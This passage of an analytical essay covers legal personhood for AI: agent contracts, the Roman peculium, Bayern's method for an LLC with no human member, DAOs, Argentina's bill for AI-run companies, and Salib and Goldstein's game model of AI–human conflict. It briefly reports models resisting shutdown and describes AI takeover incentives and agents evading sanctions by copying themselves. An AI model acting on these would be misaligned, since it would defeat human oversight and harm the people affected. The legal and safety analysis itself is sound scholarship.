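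Nadia has some protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a think tank's guide to shopping agents, explains that people may cancel some mistaken purchases if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. This is one reason many shopping agents ask for confirmation before they pay. But UETA's drafters seem to have written the rule for a customer who makes a slip while dealing with someone else's machine, such as typing 40 instead of 4. It is less clear that the rule helps a customer whose own AI system made the mistake.

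Similar questions remain open elsewhere. Australia has a rule much like section 14, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that establishing which person the contract binds takes evidence of the whole arrangement. In August 2025, the European Commission was still weighing its options, including a United Nations model law, according to *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

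Businesses cannot easily avoid responsibility for what their software tells people. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected that claim and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$800.

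Chesterman concludes that AI does not need legal personhood to take part in commerce, because the law can treat a program's error like a slip of the pen, which binds the writer. He seems right about making contracts, but these rules don't help an owner who wants to limit their losses from an AI system's actions to a fixed sum.

### The slave's fund

Roman slave owners could limit their risk through the *peculium*, a trading fund that the slave managed but the master owned. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a master who had ordered a particular deal owed the whole debt, but if the slave had made the deal while managing the fund, the master owed no more than the fund was worth.

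Suppose the slave's shop fails when the fund is worth 10,000 sesterces, and the slave owes 15,000 to an oil merchant and 2,000 to his own master. The merchant can recover at most 8,000, because the master's claim is deducted first. The Roman jurist Ulpian explained that the law presumed the master had been more diligent and had already collected his debt (*The Digest or Pandects*, trans. Scott, 1932). The master could also take back the fund whenever he liked, but he remained liable if he did so to cheat creditors. In 222 a man named Callistus, who had done business with a slave, asked the emperor whether he could sue the owner for more than the fund contained. *Callistus's Case* (Zwalve) treats this as an early dispute about limited liability.

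Scholars disagree about how close the slave-run business came to being a company. *Early elements of the corporate form* finds in it all the distinctive features of a modern corporation, including entity shielding, which protects business assets from an owner's private creditors. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014), in *Incomplete Organizations*, reply in effect that business creditors had no first claim on the fund. The second view seems better, because the oil merchant ranked behind the master himself and had to worry about the master's other debts.

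Some writers want to revive the idea for AI. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, look to Roman law for ways to hold someone responsible when an AI system causes harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium", registered capital or insurance that would pay for damage an AI agent causes. It also warns that an agent under sanctions might copy itself and return with new credentials. Chesterman thinks discarded slave law is a poor precedent and notes that legislators can already create such funds without it.

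An owner who only wants to limit his losses can form an ordinary company, which gives him more protection than a Roman master had. The digital peculium would also protect people harmed by the AI system, because the owner would have to set aside money for claims before it harmed anyone, much as drivers must carry insurance.

### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern went further and argued that American law already lets an AI system control a company that has no human owner. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members. They write most of the company's internal rules themselves, in an operating agreement. His method has four steps:

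1. One person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person and the company adopt an operating agreement.
3. The agreement requires the company to act as a particular AI system decides.
4. The member withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The AI system is not a legal person, but the company is, and its rules require it to follow the system's decisions. The company could own a bank account, rent computers to run the software and hire a lawyer. In practice, the AI system would have most of the attributes of personhood under private law, even though no legislature or judge had decided to grant them.

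The fourth step is the weak one, because the model LLC act that many states follow dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule, because the act does not list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined the model act and New York's statute, concluded that the method would not work. Bayern also proposed a version that avoids the problem, in which the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both, so that each always has a member. Scherer accepted that an AI system could control an LLC through some loophole.

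No court seems to have ruled on either version. There are also practical obstacles, since banks must find out who is behind an account. Most people who want an AI system to run a business also have little reason to withdraw, because an owner who stays on and follows the system's advice gets the same limited liability and keeps the profits.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took Bayern's argument as a warning. He feared that companies with no human controller would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. The software could also use a company's identity to trade and accumulate money without revealing what it was. LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop this, because companies can easily move to another jurisdiction and some governments compete to attract them.

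Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, says that later laws requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly answered LoPucki's argument. That answer became weaker in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners under the federal disclosure law. Where disclosure rules do apply, they identify a company's owners and controllers, but a named owner may still leave every decision to software.

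### Organisations that run on code

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps its money and many of its rules in software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Holders of its digital tokens usually vote on what it does. A 2021 Wyoming law lets a DAO register as a limited liability company managed by its members or by an algorithm. The organisation must be able to change its code, and it dissolves if it approves no proposal and takes no action for a year. A 2024 act added a non-profit form for groups of at least 100 members. Both laws protect members from the organisation's debts, but neither makes the software a legal person.

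The founders of the trading service bZx tried to do without a registered legal form. Their company ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money, a business that required federal registration. In 2021 they transferred control of the software to a DAO, later named the Ooki DAO. One founder had told users that when regulators asked for compliance, the founders would be unable to comply because they would have given everything to the community.

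The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such trading, sued the DAO itself in 2022. The DAO had no office, so the regulator delivered the court papers through a chat box on its website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, which can be sued under its common name. In June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. The judgment is a fairly weak precedent because nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO.

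The token holders also risked being liable for the DAO's debts. After a thief stole about $55 million from the service, customers sued the DAO and several people connected with it. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership, in which each partner can owe all the debts. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Argentina's president has cited this case to support a bill for companies run by AI.

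The DAO was therefore still subject to the courts, even though it had no recognised legal form. Lacking one mostly left the people behind the software exposed to personal liability, as members of English companies were before 1855, which gave them a commercial reason to register.

### Inventors and authors

Patents and copyright are harder to fit into existing forms, because they depend on who created something as well as who owns it. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing light. He claimed the patents for himself as the owner of DABUS.

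In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US federal appeals court held that an inventor must be human because the Patent Act describes inventors as "individuals". The UK Supreme Court agreed in 2023 that an inventor must be human, and added that owning a machine does not entitle someone to a patent on what it produces. An Australian judge accepted the AI system DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but an appeal court reversed the decision. South Africa granted a patent, but its patent office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements, not whether the invention is patentable.

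Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing another of his AI systems as the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeal court in Washington ruled against him. The judges noted that the Copyright Act ties the length of protection to the author's life and refers to an author's heirs and signature, none of which makes sense for a machine. Thaler argued that a company can be the legal author of its employees' work, but the judges answered that a human being must still have created the work. Quartz reports that in March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which ended it.

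These refusals are narrow. They rest on interpretations of statutes, which legislators could change. A company cannot be an inventor either, although it can own a patent. People who use AI as a tool can still obtain patents and copyright if they contribute enough. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed to the picture, and the judges would not let him argue later that he was the author.

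Work that an AI system produces alone may therefore have no copyright protection, which is a problem for a business that wants to sell it. Legislators can solve this by giving the copyright to a person. In 1988, Britain made the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be created its legal author.

### Speech through the owner

American companies could also try to protect an AI system's output through rights they or their customers already have. One possible basis is the interest of listeners, which judges relied on in the corporate speech cases.

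*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the clearest test so far of whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot service after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the lawsuit proceed. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

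A company might instead argue that the output expresses its own choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's decisions about which posts to show can be protected expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if the owners told an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and left it to work out what was hateful. According to Quartz, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that the First Amendment does not protect the output of generative AI, because nobody expresses themselves when the system produces it.

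Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has raised a different speech claim. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. According to Quartz, Anthropic argued in one of its lawsuits that forcing a company to build tools it finds unconscionable is compelled speech. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March 2026, largely because officials appeared to be punishing the company for its public criticism. Her reasoning protects Anthropic's own statements but does not decide whether Claude's output is speech.

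If companies eventually persuade courts that chatbot output is protected speech, a state would have to justify under the First Amendment any restriction on what chatbots tell people, even though no AI system would have any rights. The protection would depend on the rights of the owner or the users, so an AI system would have no claim if its owner wanted to silence it.

### AI systems in charge of a business

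A few experiments have put AI systems in charge of small businesses. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, and for a time Claude told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In a later phase, Claude was willing to agree a price for onions months before delivery, until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures trading since 1958.

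In 2026, Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with the power to choose staff. Andon Labs was the staff's legal employer, so a worker could sue the company for unpaid wages.

Brensing, who founded a group called the AGI Rights Project, is preparing a more formal trial with two limited companies in Cyprus. An AI system would run the operating company, which could own property and make contracts. A holding company would own the operating company, act as its director and keep the power to veto decisions or shut the system down. A human would control the holding company. Half the profits would pay for research, legal work and political campaigning, including for the possible recognition of AI systems, and the operating company would keep the rest. In his 2026 paper, Brensing describes the project as still under development.

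Brensing says that the holding company would bear ultimate liability, but ordinary company law does not produce that result by itself. The operating company would owe its own debts, and its owner would normally have limited liability. A customer could reach the holding company if it had guaranteed the debts, broken its duties as director or misused the structure badly enough for a court to pierce the corporate veil. Even then, the holding company would stand between the customer and the person in control. Creditors who want the protection Brensing describes should therefore ask for a written guarantee.

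## Proposals to create companies run by AI

Brensing's Cypriot companies would rely on ordinary company law. Some lawmakers have considered changing the law instead. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that robots themselves might become legal persons, but dropped the idea in 2020. In 2026 Argentina's government proposed special rules for AI-run companies. Several news reports described the rules as letting AI systems own companies.

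### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for new civil law rules on robots. Its members worried about robots that learn from experience. If such a robot injures someone by doing something nobody programmed, the victim may be unable to prove that its maker, owner or user was at fault.

The resolution listed several remedies for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last was a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, which would become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament suggested this status as a way to ensure that victims were paid.

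In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal personhood would fit. They wrote that treating a robot like a natural person would give it human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, and that companies and trusts always have human beings directing them.

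This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Parliament had asked mainly for one part of legal personhood, liability, which ships have had for centuries without acquiring human rights. An expert group advising the Commission made a better objection in 2019. It said that existing people and companies could be held liable for the harm that robots cause, and that a new legal person would help victims only if somebody gave it money to pay them. Compulsory insurance can provide that money without a new legal person.

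Parliament accepted this view in October 2020, by 626 votes to 25. Its new resolution stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. It proposed instead that operators of high-risk systems should carry insurance and pay for the harm their systems cause, even if they are not at fault, up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission proposed a milder liability law in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A separate directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software.

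The reversal fits the convenience theory well. Parliament wanted victims to be compensated, and it dropped the idea of electronic persons once it found another legal method that seemed to work at least as well.

### The Law Commission's discussion paper

The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, returned to the question in its July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. The Commission was concerned that AI could cause harm for which nobody is liable. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system from a firm that built it on another company's model, and a patient harmed by the system might be unable to show that any of the three had been careless. If the system were a legal person, the patient could sue it.

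The paper noted that this might also encourage innovation, because developers would no longer bear all the risk. But developers could also use the system to avoid claims they ought to pay. Both describe the same effect, and which description is fairer depends on whether the system has enough money or insurance to pay the patient. The Law Commission also asked which systems would qualify and which rights and duties they would have. It called legal personality a potentially radical option and did not recommend it. It has since taken up a more conventional question, whether Britain's 1987 law on defective products needs updating for software and AI.

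### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. The bill's main promoter is Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) says the bill draws on an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. The government hopes the new rules, low taxes and a promise not to regulate AI will attract technology companies to Buenos Aires.

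The government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), has more than 270 articles, but only a few concern AI. Article 14 defines an "automated company" as one that carries out its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human workers for its ordinary operation. The label applies to companies of any existing type rather than creating a new one. An automated company must declare its status in its bylaws and include "Automatizada" in its name, much as English companies had to add "Limited" in 1855.

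The definition depends on who does the work, not who makes the decisions. Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco, but the shop would not qualify because it has human staff. A business whose founder makes every important decision could qualify if software does all the other work.

The members and administrators (the equivalent of directors) of an automated company must still be human beings or juridical persons. If a company serves as administrator, it has to appoint one human being to do the job. Administrators may use AI to make decisions, but under article 102 this doesn't reduce their own liability, and they must configure the system and supervise its results.

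The draft also creates a new type of company for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A company counts as a DAO only if software is essential to how it is organised or governed. Its members can hold their shares as digital tokens, but the software must link every token to a holder with a verified identity. A DAO that removes this check is dissolved automatically.

| | Automated company | DAO |
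|---|---|---|
| Defining feature | No human workers in ordinary operation | Software essential to its organisation or governance |
| Members | People or juridical persons named in the bylaws | Token holders with verified identities |
| Who must be human | The administrator, or the person a corporate administrator appoints | The legal representative |
| Who pays for harm | The company, from its own assets | The DAO, from its own assets |
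| When that human is also liable | For fault, including poor supervision of the AI system | For intentional harm, abuse of powers, or breaking the law, the bylaws or instructions |

Suppose Lucía puts $20,000 into an automated company that delivers parcels by drone, and Martín becomes its administrator. A drone hits a cyclist, causing $100,000 in losses. The company owes the whole sum but has only $20,000. Lucía loses her investment and owes nothing more. Martín may owe the remaining $80,000 if the accident was his fault, for instance because he ignored warnings that the drones were flying too low. If he supervised them carefully, he owes nothing, because article 101 rules out liability without fault.

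The cyclist would have other options. Article 3 lets a judge disregard a company's separate legal personality if someone has used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. This doesn't require proof of fraudulent intent, but the draft requires judges to use the power sparingly. Argentina's civil code also makes anyone who carries out or profits from a risky activity liable even if they were not at fault, which might allow a claim against the drones' supplier. But article 14 does not require the company to have insurance or set money aside for victims, and members can choose how much capital to put in.

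If the business were a DAO, the cyclist would probably have an even weaker claim against the human involved, because the rules on DAOs do not require the legal representative to supervise the software. The general duties of administrators apply only where they are compatible with this type of company, so a court would have to decide whether anyone must supervise the software.

A DAO also has a promoter, who signs its founding document and is personally liable for debts incurred in setting it up, but only until it is registered. After that, no human guarantees the DAO's debts, so The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) is misleading when it describes the bill as needing "a human on the hook for its debts".

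The draft's membership rules do not support the same article's statement that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders at all, or the journalist Goñi's (2026) description of companies "fully owned by AI entities". A member must be a person in law, and nothing in those rules makes an AI system one. Before the government sent the bill, El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* observed that Argentine law had no concept of a company without people behind it, and the draft largely leaves that unchanged.

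Somebody might still try Shawn Bayern's method, in which two companies own each other and no human owns either. The draft lets one single-member company own another, and its section on relations between companies doesn't expressly forbid mutual ownership. Even then, each company would need a human administrator.

The draft's real changes are a label that warns customers, a statement that directors remain responsible for the AI systems they use, and limited liability for the members of DAOs. It gives AI systems none of the rights or duties of a legal person.

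### Milei and Harari

President Javier Milei promoted the plan in a Financial Times article in early June, inviting companies "operated by AI agents or robots" to Argentina, according to RealClearWorld's *Milei's AI Gamble* (2026). He compared these "non-human corporations" to the Dutch East India Company and said Buenos Aires could become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June. Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) gives the title of his reply as "We should not grant legal personhood to AI agents". Milei published a long answer ten days later, which his office reproduced as Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). As their titles suggest, they were partly arguing about different things, Harari about AI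 agents and Milei about AI companies. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Harari.

Harari's main concern was that if no identifiable human is responsible for a company's decisions, there may be nobody to hold liable for the harm it does. Milei answered that legal personality gives an organisation assets of its own and puts all its legal relationships in one place. He wrote that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, it matters even more to know which assets a victim can claim, and that he would rather have a company to sue "than no protection at all".

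Even without the new law, a victim would usually have someone to sue, contrary to what that comparison assumes. If Lucía ran the drones in her own name, the cyclist could claim against everything she owned. Forming a company limits the claim to $20,000. Milei's argument works better for software whose owners are anonymous or scattered around the world. A court could order even the Ooki DAO to pay, but a registered company with a named representative would have been much easier to find. Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports that Milei also expected a legal category to make such firms easier to regulate.

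Milei thought Harari had contradicted himself about punishment. Harari had argued that an AI system might behave recklessly because nobody can send it to prison. He had also argued that bankruptcy would be like death for an AI system, so it would do anything to avoid it. Milei reasoned that if AI systems fear bankruptcy as people fear death, they should be more careful than human executives and stay within the law.

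The two fears are compatible. A manager who cares only about keeping the company alive has reason to avoid bad investments, but also to commit fraud when that is the only way to avoid bankruptcy. Human managers of failing companies face the same temptation, but the threat of prison gives them a personal reason to resist it. An AI system probably would not care about the survival of a particular company, since the same software could run another one. Milei and Harari both guessed at what an AI manager would want, and neither offered evidence from systems that have run businesses.

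Milei promised that an AI-run firm would face the same penalties as a company whose human managers break the law. This is true of fines and dissolution, but human managers can also go to prison. In an AI-run firm, only the people who own, administer or represent it could be imprisoned.

Harari also warned that AI would be especially good at finding loopholes. Milei replied that people find them too, that governments can close them, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. But the response to Enron supports Harari, because it made individual people more responsible for what companies did. Courts sent several Enron executives to prison, and Congress made the heads of public companies personally certify their companies' accounts.

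In his last argument, Harari used Milei's own example, the Dutch company, against him. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company's innovation had its worst effects in Asia. In 1619 the company captured the port of Jayakarta, burned it and built Batavia in its place as the capital of an empire. According to Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari feared that AI-run companies could also come to rule over people, who would find it even harder to rebel against them. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the Dutch company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand to trade only with it.

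Milei blamed the Dutch company's conquests on the Dutch state, which had given it sovereign powers. He is right that a modern company has no such powers, and a court can seize its assets or dissolve it. Nothing in the bill would let an automated company raise an army. But his answer weakens his original comparison, because if sovereign powers explain the Dutch company's conquests, they probably explain part of its profits too. The legal form would then deserve less credit for Amsterdam's wealth than he gave it.

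Milei added that AI makes it cheaper to start a business, so he expected many small firms rather than a few giants. But the number of companies can overstate the number of separate businesses. The New York taxi owner in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* ran one business through ten small companies, and software could make such divisions much cheaper.

### Lawyers and senators

Some Argentine lawyers think the public debate has made the bill sound more important than it is. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the national company registry, said the media had made more of the bill than it contains. He pointed out that AI is not yet a legal subject in Argentina. But the headline of Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) indicates that he would go further than the government and make it one, to regulate it.

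Others are more worried. Abel reports that specialists called automated companies an "irresponsible and dangerous" idea. Civil society groups fear that the bill will help owners hide. FARN's *El Senado de remate* (2026) is mainly about a separate bill on land and private property, but its section on the company law calls that law "the vehicle that erases the trail".

This fear of impunity seems partly justified. The draft bans hidden partners and front men, and the main types of company must publish their members' names. But a member can be another company, and the bylaws don't have to name the people who own that company. The larger gap is that the cyclist could know who Lucía and Martín are and still be unable to collect $80,000 from either of them.

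Vítolo is right that the bill does not make AI a legal person, but an owner could still use an automated company to avoid compensating victims, as owners can with an ordinary company. Labour law and compulsory accident insurance give employees some protection against their employer's carelessness, whereas a company without employees mostly endangers strangers.

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June, saying there was no reason to think that AI-run companies would be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). Company lawyers and technology entrepreneurs spoke at further hearings that month, and La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) describes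 the specialists as divided.

Some of the resistance has little to do with AI. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senate of Corrientes, a northern province, asked the province's national senators to protect provincial powers, and most of the articles it listed concern company registries. A rival bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and DAOs, but has "human responsibility" in its title.

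The government's bill was still in committee on 2 October, according to Abel. Both houses would have to pass it, and under the draft it would take effect 180 days after publication. Argentina therefore could not register its first automated company before the end of March 2027.

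## Where the comparison between AI and earlier legal persons holds and where it fails

Argentina's draft law would allow a company with no human workers, but the company would still own the software. People who want AI systems themselves to be legal persons often appeal to history. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The law already treats many things that are not human as legal persons.
2. It does so when this is useful to human beings.
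3. Making AI systems legal persons would be useful to human beings.
4. Therefore the law will make them legal persons, or ought to.

Nobody seriously disputes the first step. In *Beyond Personhood*, Joffrey Baeyaert defends something like the second, arguing that legal personhood has historically served practical goals of governance rather than reflecting moral agency. That describes companies and ships well, but the Whanganui River less well. The conclusion combines a prediction with a recommendation, and each needs more support than the first three steps provide.

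As a prediction, the argument leaves out the people who would have to ask for legal status. Most successful grants had the backing of an organised group that expected to gain. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) names several groups that have promoted legal status for AI for years, including the Sentience Institute and the United Foundation for AI Rights. Like the elephants' campaigners, these groups have little to gain themselves. Businesses would be more powerful allies, but an ordinary company already gives them most of what they need.

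Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of legal recognition for AI for a different reason, which is that law develops by analogy and lawyers could build a case for AI on the decisions about business corporations. American judges extended corporate rights in roughly this way. But they refused to reason from companies to elephants, or from corporate authors to machine authors, so they may also reject an analogy between corporations and AI.

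The argument shows that legislators can make AI a legal person, but not that they should. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could do so, but that none has to and, for now, none should. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, points out that people have made the same kind of case for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees. Because the argument applies to every candidate, it can't show that AI is a good one. Legislators would also have to decide which incidents of personhood to grant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests choosing only those that solve a particular problem, such as giving people who contract with an AI system something they can penalise.

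### Five tests

The earlier cases are a good guide only if AI systems share the features that made those legal persons workable. The last column below describes an AI system without a company around it.

| | Company | Ship | Whanganui River | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans who act for it | Directors | Captain and owner | Two guardians | Not always necessary |
| Assets to pay claims | Its own property | The ship itself | A fund | None, unless somebody provides them |
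| Stable identity | An entry in a register | One hull | One place | Unclear, because software is easy to copy |
| Response to penalties | Through managers and owners | Through its owner | Through its guardians, if at all | Uncertain |
| Interests of its own | Disputed | None | Disputed | Disputed |

Chesterman thinks the analogy with companies fails because a company is a group of human beings, and people can ultimately trace its decisions to some of them, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. Requiring human members is too strict as a general test, since rivers and temple deities have none. They do have human representatives, though, and the law controls them mainly through those people. A court can replace a dishonest temple manager or imprison a company director. An AI system could be the first juridical person to sign its own contracts and instruct its own lawyers.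 It might not need a representative to act, but it would still need one so that courts could hold somebody to account.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant were worried about AI's lack of assets, and argued in 2017 that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Chesterman cites them when discussing a self-driving car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, even if the car owned nothing to pay them with.

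A court can sell a ship to pay claims against it. A trained AI model may be worth more than a ship, but it is a file. A court that seizes one copy can't easily tell whether the owner has kept another, and few buyers would pay full price for something that others may still have. The money to pay claims against an AI would therefore have to come from capital or insurance. Legislators can require both, so this difference is more a reason to attach conditions to AI personhood than to rule it out.

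An AI system is harder to identify over time than a ship. A ship that damages a pier is the same ship when a marshal finds it a year later. But if an AI agent agrees in March to deliver a translation in June, by June its developer may have updated the model, closed the session that made the promise and started ten thousand other sessions from the same file. It is unclear whether the model, the closed session or one of the new sessions owes the translation.

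Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, follow the philosopher John Locke in treating a lasting identity as what lets us blame people for what they did and hold them to their promises. They conclude that language models don't have one, because a single model runs as billions of short-lived instances and a consistent personality across those instances is not enough. They think identity would be easier to certify in a robot whose own hardware holds its long-term memory and does all its thinking, serves no other system, and cannot be backed up.

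*How to Count AIs* (2026), by law professor Peter Salib, philosopher Simon Goldstein and Yonathan Arbel, proposes a kind of company called an A-corp, which avoids having to choose which piece of software to treat as a legal person. Whatever an AI system did under the A-corp's identity would count as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not object that the system had exceeded its authority. This should work for contracts, because the other party can ask for a registration before agreeing. It helps less when a system harms a stranger without giving a name. The proposal also makes the company the legal person, as the law already does.

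A fine influences a company because its owners or managers lose money. If an AI system had no such people behind it, a fine would work only if the system itself responded to the penalty. In experiments, some AI models have resisted attempts to shut them down or change their goals, which suggests that a system can act as though some outcomes are losses. Deterrence requires that capacity, but the experiments don't show that a fine would deter an AI system.

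The last test, whether an AI system has interests of its own, matters if the case for legal personhood is moral, but not if it rests on usefulness. Nobody had to show that companies had feelings before the law let them own property. Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, looks for agency, self-awareness and an understanding of other minds, and calls the evidence about current systems "surprisingly inconclusive". Chesterman is more confident that machines only simulate these qualities.

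### Property and contracts as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the most careful defence of the third step of the argument from precedent, that AI personhood would be useful. To make humans safer, they would let advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The systems would not need to be conscious, and they would probably not need political rights.

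The argument covers AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are powerful enough to have some chance of winning a fight with us. People can control weaker systems, and a much stronger one might need nothing from us. Under present law, the developer owns the system and may delete or retrain it. The developer would want to do so if the system pursued the wrong goals, and the system would have reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with these payoffs, in which "attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently.

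| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The humans face the same choice, so each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

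The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order depends on four assumptions:

- A successful attacker can use the resources the loser would have consumed.
- Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over.
- It is better to attack than to have to defend.
- Two simultaneous attacks destroy more than one.

The model also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI systems as one player by arguing that copies with identical goals behave like a single decision-maker if they can coordinate.

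Threats of punishment don't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted helps only a little, because humans could still make the system work for them. Salib and Goldstein assume that the system's payoff would then be 1,500 and the humans' 3,500. The system would obey because attacking would bring it only 1,000, and the humans would make it work because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000.

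But this peace is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than 3,000, so they would no longer gain by keeping the AI at work. The right also requires humans to give something up, and the AI may expect them to withdraw it later.

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. In the model, each side gets 3 from every completed trade, so after 1,667 trades it has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Courts can enforce a contract for one vaccine, and then another, but a treaty promising not to fight would be worthless because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Property rights let the system keep what it earns,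 and the right to sue discourages people from bargaining by threats.

If this worked, it would also help with two of the tests, because an AI system with its own money could pay its victims and would have something to lose if it broke the law.

Trade makes peace the best outcome for everyone, but it doesn't eliminate the danger. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so war remains stable if neither side trusts the other. Salib and Goldstein accept that law would then matter partly because it coordinates expectations.

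The count of 1,667 trades also assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that relaxing this assumption would generally just require more trades, but that is true only for very patient traders. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

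In practice, a side that attacked late would probably also keep what it had already earned, so only the prospect of future trade could restrain it. Humans would therefore always need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans might have it even if AI becomes better at every task. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour can sensibly pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could finish in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. An AI system short of computer chips might similarly hire people to look after its servers, since people don't need chips to live. The reasoning fails if the system is short of energy, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

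Human conflicts provide reasonable evidence that trade restrains people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is weaker evidence about AI systems, which may not need trading partners for as long as people do.

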